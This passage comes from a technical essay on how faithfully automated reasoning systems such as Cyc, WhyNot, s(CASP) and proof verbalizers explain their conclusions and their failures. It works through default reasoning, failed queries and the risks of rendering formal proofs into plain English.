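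A sceptical engine also needs to show the arguments on both sides for some conclusions that it accepts. Suppose that Quakers are typically doves and Republicans are typically hawks, that nobody is both a dove and a hawk, and that doves and hawks are both typically interested in politics. Nixon, who is a Quaker and a Republican, is interested in politics in both extensions, so the engine accepts that conclusion. But it accepts neither that he is a dove nor that he is a hawk, so a trace containing only the argument through doves would rely on a step the engine does not accept.

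The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a conclusion "floating" when each of two incompatible arguments supports it. It cites John Horty's view that floating conclusions are acceptable when the benefit of drawing conclusions is large compared with the harm of being wrong, and that reasoners should avoid them when errors would do serious harm. A user can't make that judgement without seeing that the conclusion rests on incompatible arguments.

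### How Cyc weighs arguments for and against

Cyc also has to choose between conflicting defaults. For Fred, the Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, Lenat and Marcus describe three arguments.

| Argument | Conclusion about Fred | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home | Speaks mainly Spanish | Loses to the more specific argument about Vitoria |
| Most residents of Vitoria speak mainly Basque | Speaks mainly Basque | Wins |
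| Comparatively few people speak Basque | Does not speak Basque | Loses because it is weak and very general |

To understand why Cyc answered "Basque", a user needs to see all three arguments, the preference that decided between them, and whether Cyc finished looking for others. For example, if Fred had recently moved from Madrid, and most people who make that move keep speaking Spanish at home, Cyc might have answered "Basque" only because it ran out of time before it found the argument for "Spanish".

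Cyc's design makes its preferences between conflicting defaults easier to explain than the order of MYCIN's rules. Guha (1990), in *The Representation of Defaults in Cyc*, explains that the team put the method for choosing between defaults in the knowledge base because the best method was likely to change. Cyc could therefore cite a preference in an explanation as it cites any other rule.

Some of the preferences may be poor. In the 1997 critique *CYC*, Copeland objected to a criterion that favoured arguments with fewer steps. Copeland's counterexample is a two-step argument with an absurd conclusion. It starts from two contradictory statements, A and not-A. The first step derives "A or the world ended ten minutes ago" from A. The second combines this with not-A to conclude that the world ended ten minutes ago. If Cyc chose an answer by counting steps, a faithful explanation would have to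 include that fact, and many users would then rightly trust the answer less.

### Confidence along a chain of defaults

Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that a long chain of logical steps can lead to an error when each step is only usually true. If six independent steps each have a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all six hold is 0.95⁶, or about 74%.

| Number of steps | All hold if each has a 95% chance | All hold if each has a 99% chance |
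|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 6 | 74% | 94% |
| 14 | 49% | 87% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |

Lenat and Marcus's argument about the smiling parent uses six common-sense rules, and they call its conclusion "extremely likely". That description is reasonable if each rule holds 99% of the time, but not if each holds 95% of the time. Cyc's hundred-step arguments can be reliable only if most steps have very few or no exceptions.

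These percentages measure how likely the argument is to work. The conclusion may be more likely than that, because it could be true for another reason. For example, a parent whose daughter takes her first step might be smiling about something else.

The calculation also fails if the steps are not independent. Suppose all six depend on one register, which is either entirely right or entirely wrong. The steps then hold or fail together, and the chance that all six hold is 95%. At the other extreme, if no two steps fail in the same case, the chance that one fails is 6 × 5% = 30%, so the chance that all six hold is 70%.

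A more serious problem is that a general rate may not apply to a particular case. In an example from Reiter and Criscuolo, high school dropouts are typically adults, and adults are typically employed. If both rules held 95% of the time, multiplying would give a 90% chance that a dropout has a job. But we can infer little about adults who dropped out of school from the employment rate for adults in general, so the real figure could be far lower. Reiter and Criscuolo would draw no conclusion from these two rules about whether a dropout is employed. They repair the second rule by restricting it to adults whom the system has no reason to think are dropouts.

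A reader who checks a trace line by line may find six convincing steps and not notice that the whole argument fails about a quarter of the time. A percentage would help, but it would not always describe what the engine did. The truth values in Cycorp's glossary distinguish assertions that can have exceptions from those that currently have none, but they don't measure how common the exceptions are. A trace could faithfully mark which steps are defaults, but a 74% chance that the whole argument holds would be calculated afterwards.

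### What a fuller trace would cost

A faithful trace of a default conclusion has to account for the exceptions the engine checked, the limits on its search and the arguments it rejected. Recording all of this in full would be impractical because a failed search has to cover every path, while a proof needs only one that succeeds. With two rules to try for each goal and a depth of ten steps, a single failed search covers 2¹⁰ = 1,024 branches. An argument with six defaults and twenty possible exceptions to each would need 120 such searches, or 122,880 branches.

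Most of this can safely go. If a search covered every possible proof, the order in which it did so made no difference to the result, and "searched completely, none found" is an adequate summary. If the search stopped early, the trace should give the limit and the goal the engine was working on:

```
free_entry(ana)             by R3, a default rule
    discount(ana)           by R1
        student(ana)        fact F2
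    not suspended(ana)      no proof found; stopped at 10 steps
                            not yet checked: suspension at museum 11
```

This trace is one line longer than the original and gives the clerk a reason to call museum 11. An engine that follows links from Tweety could print a similar line stating how far it searched. It should not list exceptions as checked, because it never checked for penguins or ostriches individually.

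Rejected arguments can take up more room, because each may be as long as the winning one. In *Justification and Defeat*, the philosopher John Pollock describes a graph of an agent's reasoning with links showing what supports each conclusion and which conclusions defeat others. A display based on this graph could give each defeated argument one line with the reason it lost, adding two lines to Fred's explanation, and let the user open each line for more detail.

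Cyc can display defeated arguments because it builds the opposing arguments before comparing them. An engine that stops at the first extension may never build the argument that Nixon is not a pacifist, in which case it has no defeated argument to display. A faithful trace would have to show that the engine applied the Quaker rule first and did not look for a conflicting rule.

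## Explaining why a conclusion was not reached

When an engine fails to reach a conclusion, it has no proof of it to print. Chalupsky and Russ point out that standard explanation tools all start from a proof, so they can't explain a failed query. Telling the user that everything the engine tried had failed would be true but unhelpful.

Suppose a clerk asks whether another visitor, Ben, gets a discount. The engine makes an open-world assumption, so it answers "unknown" when it can prove neither a statement nor its opposite. Five of the causes Chalupsky and Russ list could produce this answer.

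| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | Ben is a student, but nobody recorded it | Add the fact |
| Missing rule | Teachers get a discount, but nobody wrote the rule | Add the rule |
| Contradicted query | The records rule out a discount for Ben | Correct the clerk's belief or the records |
| Incomplete reasoner | The proof needs a kind of step the engine can't take | Use another engine |
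| Exhausted time | The proof takes twelve steps and the engine stops at ten | Raise the limit |

A conclusion doesn't follow from the knowledge base if a needed fact or rule is missing, or if the knowledge base is consistent and contradicts the conclusion. But if the engine is incomplete or runs out of time, it may fail to prove a conclusion that does follow. An engine can detect and report a timeout, but many other failures produce no warning.

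### Partial proofs in WhyNot

Chalupsky and Russ's tool, WhyNot, looks for proofs that would succeed if the knowledge base contained a few more facts. They built it into PowerLoom and connected it to a version of Cyc's knowledge base with over 1,000,000 facts and 35,000 rules.

A partial proof of a statement q is a proof

{p₁, …, pₙ} ⊢ q

in which the system doesn't know whether one or more of the premises are true. Every failed query has a trivial partial proof, {q} ⊢ q, which amounts to telling the user that the answer would have been yes if q had been known. WhyNot therefore scores partial proofs to find more useful ones. A single statement scores 1 if the system finds it true, −1 if false and 0 if unknown. Several conditions joined by "and" get a weighted average,

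s(p₁ ∧ … ∧ pₙ) = Σ w(pᵢ)s(pᵢ) / Σ w(pᵢ)

unless one of them is false, in which case the whole conjunction scores −1. When a rule derives q from p, the score is s(q) = d · s(p), where the factor d penalises steps deeper in the proof.

In Chalupsky and Russ's example, a user asks whether Fred speaks German. The knowledge base records that Fred, Phil and Susi are people, that Phil is Fred's parent and that German is the national language of Germany. Its rules imply that people speak the language of the country they are citizens of, that their native language is that of the country they were born in, and that they speak a parent's native language. The system answers "unknown", and WhyNot finds these partial proofs:

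| What the knowledge base would need to contain | Score |
|---|---|
| Phil was born in Germany | 0.708 |
| Fred is a German citizen | 0.556 |
| Susi is Fred's parent and was born in Germany | 0.208 |

WhyNot normally hides proofs that score below 0.3, so the user sees only the first two. It also rejects a proof in which Fred is his own parent, because the knowledge base rules that out.

Chalupsky and Russ don't print the weights behind these scores, but we can work them out. A condition such as "Fred is a person" must have a weight of 0.25, because it is usually true and adds little information, while the other conditions have a weight of 1. The citizenship proof then scores (0.25 + 0 + 1) / 2.25 = 0.556. For the proof about Phil's birthplace, the same calculation gives 0.556, which we multiply by 0.75 because the step is deeper, to get 0.417. Averaging this with 1, for the known fact that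 Phil is Fred's parent, gives (1 + 0.417) / 2 = 0.708.

The score therefore measures how much of a proof the knowledge base already contains. The proof about Phil ranks first because it includes an extra known fact, although nothing suggests that Phil is more likely to have been born in Germany than Fred is to be a German citizen. The list also leaves out the obvious hypothesis that Fred was born in Germany, which would score about 0.53 by the same formula, well above the threshold.

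The statement missing from a partial proof is sometimes false. When a user asked Cyc whether anthrax can lethally infect animals, the query failed. WhyNot found the fact that anthrax can infect mammals, and a rule that an organism that can infect one kind of host can also infect subtypes of that host. The only statement missing was that animals are a kind of mammal, which is false. The question was too general for the rule, and a user who added the missing statement would damage the knowledge base.

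WhyNot also searches differently from the engine whose failure it explains. An ordinary search abandons a set of conditions as soon as one fails, but WhyNot goes on to check the others, because the failed one may be the missing fact. This takes longer, and on Cyc's knowledge base WhyNot ran out of time before trying some rules, so Chalupsky and Russ gave each applicable rule an equal share of the remaining time. To explain a failed Cyc query, WhyNot runs PowerLoom's engine on Cyc's facts and rules, so the explanation comes from a different program's search, which may have tried rules that Cyc never reached.

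WhyNot, which had a limit of three minutes per query, took about 30 seconds to explain the anthrax failure the first time and under five seconds when run again. This was much faster than debugging by hand, but Chalupsky and Russ had not yet measured how much the tool helped its users.

### False statements in answer set programs

Answer set programming, a form of logic programming, treats a statement as false unless the rules support it. A solver looks for answer sets, which are sets of statements that the rules support if everything outside the set is false. A program may have one answer set, several or none. *Answering the "why" in Answer Set Programming* (Fandinno and Schulz, 2018) surveys ways of explaining why a statement is in an answer set or missing from it.

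One of their examples concerns James Bond, whose enemy has drugged his drink. The drug paralyses him unless he has had an antidote, which he gets every day except on holidays:

```
r1:  paralysed <- drugged, not antidote
r2:  antidote  <- not holiday
     drugged
```

The only answer set contains "drugged" and "antidote", so Bond is not paralysed. An off-line justification explains this by following the rules. Only r1 could make him paralysed, and it doesn't apply because he has had the antidote. He has had the antidote by r2, because it isn't a holiday. It isn't a holiday because no fact or rule makes it one.

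Another method, why-not provenance, lists changes to the program that would make the statement true. In this example, the changes are adding the fact that Bond is paralysed, adding the fact that it is a holiday, or deleting r2. The first is as unhelpful as WhyNot's trivial proof. The other two show what prevents the conclusion that Bond is paralysed, but neither describes anything the solver did.

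Basic causal justifications don't explain why a statement is false, because they treat falsity as the default. This can also leave a gap in the explanation of a true statement. For example, if we add the fact that it is a holiday, Bond gets no antidote and is paralysed. The basic causal justification for his paralysis cites the drug and r1 but omits the holiday, even though the drug would have had no effect if it had not been a holiday.

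An explanation of why a statement is false must show that every rule for it fails. If Ben is not a student, not a resident and not under 25, the museum's student rule fails for one reason and its rule for young residents fails for two. A minimal explanation gives one reason for each rule, so there are 1 × 2 = 2 minimal explanations. As with minimal justifications, their number can grow exponentially. Fandinno and Schulz show this with a light that stays on because nobody presses either of the two switches that together turn it off. At each moment, either unpressed switch is enough to explain why the light didn't go off.

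Sometimes the only explanation is that the solver made a choice. If p holds unless q does, and q holds unless p does, there are two answer sets, one containing p and the other containing q. In the set containing p, an off-line justification labels the falsity of q "assume". The label is faithful because no fact or rule favours p over q.

*An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur, 2026) reviews fifteen explanation methods and notes that most are post hoc, so they have to reconstruct the reasoning behind a result. For example, the tool xASP2 starts from a finished answer set, works out a minimal set of statements to assume false, and then builds a graph of rules leading to the statement in question. xclingo explains only statements that are in the answer set. *XAI-LAW* (2026) applies versions of both tools to legal decisions and reports that producing an explanation graph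 took an average of 1.65 seconds in 30 test cases.

### Proving the negative answer

The system s(CASP) can avoid much of this reconstruction by proving that a statement is false. Arias, Carro and colleagues (2020), in *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming*, explain that it works backward from a query, like Prolog, and automatically writes "dual" rules for when each original rule fails. If p has k rules, then p is false when all of them fail:

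¬(p₁ ∨ … ∨ pₖ) = ¬p₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬pₖ

For the museum's discount, the dual rules would be:

```
not discount(X)  <-  R1 fails for X, R2 fails for X
R1 fails for X   <-  not student(X)
R2 fails for X   <-  not resident(X)
R2 fails for X   <-  resident(X), not under_25(X)
```

If Ben is a 40-year-old resident who is not a student, s(CASP) can prove from these rules that he gets no discount and print a tree containing the steps of that proof. In the tree's standard English wording, each "not" becomes "there is no evidence that", so a clerk is less likely to mistake a missing record for a confirmed fact.

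According to *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (Tudor, Zeng et al., 2025), the justification for a failed query in s(CASP) is the trace of the negated query. This trace is faithful to how the system established the negative answer, but it does not record the attempt to prove the original statement. It also depends on the closed-world assumption.

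The trace may give only one of several reasons why a conclusion was not reached. Arias and colleagues use a program that recommends an artificial lens inside the eye for Peter, a short-sighted patient who is short of money. The program could reject laser surgery either because Peter is short of money or because it has already chosen a corrective lens. The trace mentions only the money because Arias and colleagues designed the dual rules to avoid redundant explanations.

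If we give Peter rich parents, the program has two answer sets, one with laser surgery and one with a corrective lens. Surgery becomes a possible answer but not the only one, although Peter might conclude that he would get it if he could afford it.

Producing these explanations made s(CASP) at most 15% slower when Arias and colleagues tested it on a program that encodes nearly 80 pages of guidance on treating heart failure. For the same query, xclingo took almost two minutes because it processed all 1,024 answer sets, while s(CASP) took 0.35 seconds to produce the part relevant to the query.

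Another approach, used in *A decision-support system applied to Law* (2026), is to evaluate the parts of a query in a fixed order and use that order to explain a failure. This keeps the explanation close to what the system did when it ran, but a user who corrects the part that failed may then find that a later part fails too.

### Counterexamples and missing premises

Ontology tools can explain a missing conclusion with a counterexample or through abduction. A counterexample is a situation in which every statement in the knowledge base is true and the expected conclusion is false. Abduction looks for statements that would make the conclusion follow if they were added to the knowledge base. *Why Not?* (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of Evee, a plugin for the ontology editor Protégé, that offers both.

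*Rethinking Explanations* (Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about hiring. A company hires qualified AI experts, and anyone who publishes or works in an AI field is an AI expert. Alice and Bob are both qualified. Alice publishes in machine learning, while Bob publishes in pure mathematics. It follows that the company hires Alice, but not that it hires Bob.

In one counterexample, Bob publishes only in mathematics, works outside AI, is not an AI expert and doesn't get the job. This is consistent with the knowledge base, so it proves that "Bob is hired" doesn't follow. It doesn't prove that Bob wasn't hired, since the knowledge base leaves open whether he also works in AI.

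For abduction, Mahmood and colleagues look for a set of facts H such that

- the knowledge base and H are consistent,
- the knowledge base and H together entail the conclusion,
- no smaller part of H would do.

They give four possible hypotheses for Bob: he is hired, he is an AI expert, he publishes in machine learning, or he works in machine learning. Each would be enough by itself. The first is trivial, and the logic doesn't favour any of the other three. A tool that shows only one of them may lead Bob to think he has to publish in machine learning when a job in the field would also be enough.

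If a counterexample exists, the conclusion doesn't follow from the knowledge base, and a sound engine could not have proved it even with more time. Chalupsky and Russ note that McGuinness produced counterexamples for description logics, where a complete reasoner's failure to find a proof shows that there isn't one. They could not rely on this for WhyNot because its logic is more expressive and its reasoner is incomplete. For a knowledge base like Cyc's, a program may find neither a proof nor a counterexample.

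### Why Alice and not Bob?

People who ask why something didn't happen often have a particular alternative in mind. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that a good answer to "Why P rather than Q?" cites a cause of P that had no counterpart in the case of Q. P is called the "fact" and Q the "foil".

*Can You Tell the Difference?* (Koopmann, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) shows why it isn't enough to explain separately why one conclusion was reached and another was not. In its example, a candidate gets an interview if they are qualified and have published in a journal, and leading a research group or having funding makes them qualified. Alice has a journal paper, leads a group and has funding. Bob has published only at a conference and has neither a group nor funding on record. One program might explain that Alice got an interview because of her journal paper and her group. Another might explain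 that Bob would have got one with a journal paper and funding. Bob would then have to work out whether the group or the funding made the difference.

Their method applies the same pattern to both people and divides it into what they have in common and what only Alice has. Both have published something, but only Alice's publication is in a journal and only she has funding. The method can also compare them on leading a group. The rules don't allow postdocs to lead groups, and Bob is a postdoc, so this explanation needs a "conflict set" containing the fact that would have to change.

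| Comparison | What they have in common | What Bob lacks | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Both have published | A journal paper and funding | None |
| Group | Both have published, and the group exists | A journal paper and leadership of the group | Bob is a postdoc |

A program that avoids conflicts will choose the funding comparison, while one that looks for the most common ground will choose the group comparison. Both comparisons are correct, so which one Bob sees depends on the designer's criterion. The reasoner may have established Alice's interview through her group even when the explanation given to Bob is about her funding.

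The foil can also be a different conclusion about the same person. Mahmood and colleagues ask, for example, why the system classifies Bob as a theorist and not as an AI expert. Eiter and colleagues describe a similar method for answer set programs. In their example, the owner of a 25-year-old donkey will sell it unless it becomes a musician, but the program forbids musicians over 21. To explain why the donkey is sold instead of becoming a musician, the method keeps as much of the program as it can and identifies the age limit as a rule whose removal would let the donkey become a musician. Eiter and colleagues think such answers can address what the user has misunderstood.

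### When the search ran out of time

Partial proofs, abduction and contrastive explanations each describe a slightly different situation in which the query would have succeeded, such as one where Phil was born in Germany or one where Bob has a journal paper and funding. They therefore don't show how the engine searched. Suppose one engine tries every rule about Fred's languages, another stops after the first, and both answer "unknown". WhyNot would explain both failures the same way because it works from the same facts and rules each time.

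A defender can reply that most people want to know what change would produce the conclusion. An editor needs to know which fact to add, and a rejected candidate wants to know what to change. These are good uses, and the explanation can serve them without being faithful to the search. Čyras and colleagues put "Why did the system not reach a different outcome?" in the same category as "What if different information were used?" But the two questions have different answers when the knowledge base already contained everything the conclusion needed.

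Suppose the museum's engine again has a one-second limit, and Ben is now a 20-year-old resident who is not a student. The engine is still searching university records to check the student rule when time runs out, so Ben gets no discount, although the knowledge base entails that he should get one.

A complete abduction program would find that no facts need to be added, which would alert the museum to a problem with the search. There would also be no counterexample. But a repair tool with its own time limit might reach only the student rule before it runs out of time, and report that Ben would get a discount if he were a student. This is true, and Ben could enrol at a university and get his discount. But because he already qualified, the explanation would still mislead him about why the museum turned him down.

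The faithful answer is that time ran out. MYCIN could answer questions about rules it had considered because it kept its failed attempts, and the museum's engine could keep a similar record:

```
discount(ben)       not proved; stopped after 1 second
    by R1           unfinished: still searching for student(ben)
    by R2           not tried
```

From this, Ben would know to ask the museum to run the query again with more time.

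## Turning formal proofs into ordinary language

Ben is unlikely to read a formal record of the rules an engine tried, so a person or a program has to put it into words for him. This is called rendering, and proofs need it too. Premise 4, that the rendered version has the same content as the record, can be false even when the record is perfect. In a mailing-list message, Halpin (2005) agreed that most people who want to check a statement will rely most on the English explanation, and warned that a wrong one could give them a false sense of security.

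A rendering program has four jobs. It selects the steps worth mentioning, puts them in order, groups them into sentences and chooses the words.

### From proof steps to sentences

One of the first such programs was Chester's EXPOUND, from 1976. According to Holland-Minkley, Barzilay and Constable's *Verbalization of High-Level Formal Proofs* (1999), it left out certain kinds of small step wherever they occurred, or mentioned them without giving details. It then used a graph of which steps depended on which to put them in order, and translated them one at a time with templates. In *The Presentation of Proofs at the Assertion Level*, Huang (1993) found such texts tolerable for proofs of fewer than a dozen lines but far too tedious for proofs of several hundred.

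Huang looked at how mathematics textbooks justify their steps and found that they often cite a definition or theorem instead of a rule of logic. A textbook might state that a is in F because a is in U and U is a subset of F. In pure logic, this takes five steps:

1. Put U and F into the definition of a subset: U is a subset of F if and only if everything in U is in F.
2. Keep one direction: if U is a subset of F, everything in U is in F.
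3. U is a subset of F, so everything in U is in F.
4. Apply this to a: if a is in U, a is in F.
5. a is in U, so a is in F.

Huang's procedure finds groups of steps like this and replaces each group with a single step that cites the definition. A reader who knows the definition loses nothing, because they can work out the five steps again. *Abstracting Web Agent Proofs into Human-Level Justifications* (Furtado, Pinheiro and colleagues, 2007) applies a similar idea to programs on the web, using a library of patterns to replace machine-level rules with more meaningful ones.

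Huang's system PROVERB puts these larger steps into words after another program has rewritten the prover's original proof. Huang's *Planning Argumentative Texts* describes how the system orders them. PROVERB has fixed plans for common patterns, such as a proof by cases. It also has general principles, such as presenting a short branch before a long one so that the reader doesn't have to remember the branching point for long. The order of the sentences therefore depends partly on what is easy to read.

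PROVERB then decides how much of each step to put into words. Huang's *Planning Reference Choices for Argumentative Texts* explains that it can state a premise, hint at it or omit it, depending on how recently the text mentioned the premise and whether the reader is likely to have it in mind. For example, PROVERB's sentence "Since a is an element of U, a is an element of F" omits the premise that U is a subset of F and the definition of a subset. The sentence is a bad argument by itself, but PROVERB omits only premises that the text has already established, so an attentive reader can supply what is missing. *Proof Verbalization as an Application of NLG* (Huang and Fiedler, 1997) describes a later stage that paraphrases and combines the statements before another program produces grammatical sentences.

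Holland-Minkley and colleagues started from proofs in Nuprl, a system in which a person guides the prover with large steps called tactics. One proof about subtraction has eight tactic steps, which expand into 674 primitive steps. To find out whether tactics match the steps people would describe, the researchers asked nine people to write English versions of fourteen proofs and collected 52 texts. In 64% of the matches between the proofs and the texts, one tactic step corresponded to one sentence. About half of the exceptions arose because the proof split into cases or the writer treated one case as analogous to another.

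Their program's text for the subtraction proof leaves out a useful step. In the last case, the formal proof establishes that c = 0 and then substitutes 0 for c. The English goes straight to a rewritten formula without mentioning that c = 0, so a reader can't tell why the rewriting is allowed. Unlike the premise that PROVERB omits, c = 0 appears nowhere in the text.

### Cyc's English explanations

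Cyc also uses templates. In an example from *Common Sense Reasoning* (Panton, Matuszek and colleagues, 2006), the formal statement that termites have a diet of wood becomes "Termites typically eat wood." Cyc can produce either terse English that may be ambiguous or more precise English that may be wordy and stilted. Further rules join the steps of an argument into a paragraph.

The word "typically" seems to mean that the statement has exceptions. Cyc does record whether an assertion is true by default or without exception, but the template that Panton and colleagues print doesn't use this information. It inserts "typically" into every statement about diet, even one that has no exceptions. A default statement about something else would get the word only if someone had written it into the template for that kind of statement.

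A word-for-word translation of a formula can make a default rule read as if it had no exceptions. Lenat and Marcus write the rule that people love their children as a formula about every parent and every child, although they consider it true only by default. Nothing in the formula marks the rule as a default, so the renderer has to get that information from elsewhere in the knowledge base.

While working on a question, Cyc keeps in memory the facts, rules and calculations behind each successful proof. It then reasons about the proof to decide how best to present it. The explanation is interactive, and users can trace a step to its outside source if it has one. If deduction fails, Cyc may complete an argument with plausible conjectures. A conjecture looks just like a known fact when both are in plain English, so it matters that the user can confirm or reject each one.

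### Three explanations of Ana's free entry

The proof that Ana gets in free uses the fact that she is a student, the student rule R1, the default rule R3 and a search that found no suspension. Here are three ways to render it:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Literal | The records list Ana as a student. Students get a discount, so Ana gets one. A search found no proof that Ana is suspended. People with a discount get in free unless there is evidence that they are suspended. So Ana gets in free. |
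| Fluent | The museum confirmed that Ana is in good standing and gave her a student discount. Discount holders always get in free if there are no suspensions, so Ana gets in free. |
| Short | Ana gets in free because she is a student. |

The fluent and short versions are easier to read, but they could lead a reader to several false conclusions. The literal version could also lead to one of these.

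| Distortion | Where it occurs | What a reader might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped premise | The short version omits the search for a suspension | A suspended student gets in free |
| Lost quantifier scope | The fluent version has "if there are no suspensions" | One visitor's suspension ends free entry for everyone |
| Default stated as a certainty | The fluent version has "confirmed" and "always" | No new record could change the answer |
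| "Because" heard as "only because" | The short version gives one ground | Ana will have to pay as soon as she graduates |
| Everyday word for a formal term | All three versions have "student" | A schoolchild qualifies, even if the museum counts only university students |
| Order that suggests a cause | The fluent version puts good standing before the discount | Suspended students also lose their discount |

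Real systems drop premises from their explanations for good reasons. *Highlighting User Related Advice* (McKeown and Weida, 1988) describes ADVISOR, a system that recommends courses to university students. It recommends a course if the student is able to take it, it advances the student's plans, there is no reason against it, and the student can still graduate on time, but the explanation covers only the student's plans. A student who wants to concentrate on AI is told that the introductory course is an AI course and that all the other AI courses require it. This explanation is relevant and concise, but a friend who has the same plans and hasn't taken the prerequisites could read it and think the advice applies to both of them.

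ADVISOR's other omissions are safer. It leaves out repetition, details that the chosen verb implies, and obvious statements, such as that the second semester of the junior year is a semester. It also changes the order of the reasoning. Its rule works backwards from the latest semester, while the text lists missing courses from earlier semesters in the order a student would take them.

"Because" can mislead people about a refusal too. ADVISOR stopped checking conditions when one failed, so its explanation could leave out other obstacles. McKeown and Weida were changing the program to give all the reasons for a negative answer.

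Lenat and Marcus illustrate quantifier scope with two sentences, "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother." The grammar is the same but the logic is different:

- There is an x such that, for every Swede y, x is y's king.
- For every Swede y, there is an x such that x is y's mother.

People understand both sentences correctly because they know about kings and mothers. They can't rely on background knowledge to interpret "Every gallery has a guide", which could mean one guide for the whole museum or one for each gallery. A renderer can prevent the confusion by writing "its own guide" or "the same guide".

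An explanation can also suggest a cause where the proof contains only an inference. In the flagpole example, "The pole is six metres tall because its shadow is six metres long" suggests that the shadow causes the pole's height. "We can tell from the shadow that the pole is six metres tall" avoids this.

### Do readers draw the right conclusions?

The literal version avoids most of these distortions, but its accuracy doesn't help readers who can't follow the argument. Horridge and colleagues tested minimal justifications, which leave out the intermediate steps, so their study does not show how well people would understand a complete proof in English.

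Testing a rendering directly would mean asking readers about cases other than the one it explains. After reading about Ana, they could be asked whether a suspended student gets in free and whether Ana would have to pay after graduating. All the false conclusions in the table above could serve as test questions. Asking people whether an explanation is clear would not expose these mistakes, since the short version of Ana's proof is clear. The Nuprl study would not expose them either, because it examined what people wrote about proofs, not what others understood from those texts.

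### Rebuilding the proof from the text

Lenat and Marcus suggest that language models could help with Cyc's stilted English. A language model writes fluently but can add a premise or step that was not in the proof. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) describes a way to catch such additions.

A verification certificate is a record that supports a claim about how a system behaves. For example, it might list a path of states by which a payment can reach approval. The method has three stages:

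1. A neural network turns the certificate into English. It can copy the names of states directly, which prevents it from misspelling or inventing them.
2. A second network sees only the English and tries to reconstruct the certificate.
3. An ordinary program compares the reconstruction with the original.

If C is the set of facts in the original and C′ the set in the reconstruction, the program calculates

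soundness = |C ∩ C′| / |C′|

completeness = |C ∩ C′| / |C|

Soundness is the share of the reconstructed facts that were in the original, and completeness is the share of the original facts that appear in the reconstruction. A text passes if its reconstruction contains no wrong facts. Rodriguez and colleagues treat completeness as an editorial matter, because the right amount of detail depends on the certificate and the reader.

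Ana's proof has six parts: the student fact, R1, the discount, the failed search for a suspension, R3 and free entry. From "Ana gets in free because she is a student", a conservative program would reconstruct only the student fact and free entry. Soundness is then 2/2, or 100%, and completeness is 2/6, or 33%. Under this choice, the sentence passes even though it omits the search for a suspension, on which the answer depends.

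Rodriguez and colleagues tested their method on 420 certificates from financial compliance, and 90.0% of the texts passed. With wordings absent from the networks' training data, 82.4% passed. Of the 42 texts that failed the main test, 20 gave a state the wrong role, 14 left out states in a way that led to a faulty reconstruction, and 8 misdescribed the structure, for example by presenting a repeating cycle as the path leading up to it.

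The 90.0% pass rate depends heavily on choosing among several texts. The system can write up to 37 versions, and for the harder kinds of certificate it keeps the one whose reconstruction covers the most of the original. The best single setting passed only 61.7% of the time. Because the second network's reconstructions both help choose the text and decide whether it passes, selection may favour texts that this network can decode but other readers would misunderstand. Rodriguez and colleagues call their figure a lower bound, because the second network makes mistakes even with good texts, but acknowledge they can't fully rule out the two networks adapting to each other.

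Four large language models also attempted the same round trip, with one model writing each text and a separate copy or a different model reconstructing the certificate. The best of the sixteen pairs passed 76.1% of the time, without the benefit of choosing among many versions. The models misspelled names, left states out of long lists and confused the roles of states.

On average, texts passed 73.7% of the time when the same model did both jobs and 69.7% when two different models did. Rodriguez and colleagues think each model has its own conventions for explaining things, which other models sometimes misinterpret. People may not share those conventions either. The people who run the compliance processes found the trained system's texts understandable, but Rodriguez and colleagues left a formal test with human readers for later.

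### A renderer that sees only the trace

Another way to prevent invented steps is to turn the proof into prose without a language model. *Moxia* (Bruno, 2026) describes a system for mathematics problems that uses a language model, where needed, only to put the question into a fixed form. An ordinary program then works out the answer and lists its steps, each with an action, a justification and a result. A second program, which contains no language model and has no access to the original question, turns the list into prose.

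One problem is to count the ways seven people can sit around a round table if no two of three particular people sit together. The language model supplies only the numbers 7 and 3. The solving program counts 3! = 6 ways to seat the other four people, which leaves four gaps between them. It then counts 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways to place the three people in separate gaps, and multiplies 6 by 24 to get 144. The explanation contains these steps because they are in the list.

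In a test on 5,000 problems, Moxia gave 4,780 correct answers, all but ten of them with an explanation. For seven of those ten, the part of the program that writes the steps could not handle the problem, and Moxia reported that no explanation was available. Leaving the explanation out is better than making one up, but these cases show that Moxia can reach a correct answer without being able to list the steps. The renderer cannot check whether the list accurately describes the calculation.

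A renderer without a language model can still produce false statements. Moxia also turns many of its derivations into theorems for the proof checker Lean. When Bruno first checked the theorems the system was giving users, seven failed, including two false statements attached to correct answers. He corrected them before releasing the results. English has no equivalent of Lean to catch such mistakes. If a programmer chose "is in good standing" as the wording for a failed search for a suspension, Ana's explanation would contain that mistake every time.

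The two methods are both good at preventing additions, but they do much less about the six distortions in Ana's explanations.

| Problem | Reconstructing the proof from the text | Letting the renderer see only the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Invented step | Usually catches it | Prevents it, unless the fixed wording implies one |
| Dropped premise | Measures the loss but can still pass the text | Does not prevent it |
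| Lost quantifier scope | Catches it only if the second network chooses the wrong meaning | Does not prevent ambiguous wording |
| Default stated as a certainty | Can catch it if the formal record marks defaults | Can prevent it if the trace marks defaults and the wording includes them |
| "Only because" | Misses it | Does not prevent it |
| Everyday word for a formal term | Misses it if both networks learned the same word | Does not prevent it |
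| Order that suggests a cause | Can catch a changed sequence, but not a false impression of cause | Does not prevent it |

Neither method can detect when a reader takes "because" to mean "only because", since the reader supplies the word "only". The short version of Ana's proof contains nothing false, and comparing it with the proof would not reveal that she also qualifies through her residence and age.

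### What the reader should be able to expand

One defence of shorter texts is that people can't understand a proof unless some of it is left out. Readers would learn little about subtraction from 674 steps, and a literal account of Ana's free entry would annoy most visitors. Lenat and Marcus ask for explanations that leave out what the user already knows. On this view, a text that gives the main reason is more faithful in practice than a complete one that nobody reads.

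This is a good reason to omit steps that the reader can fill in, such as the five logical steps behind the definition of a subset, but a poor reason to omit the search for a suspension. Visitors don't know that the museum keeps records of suspensions, so they can't guess that the answer depends on them.

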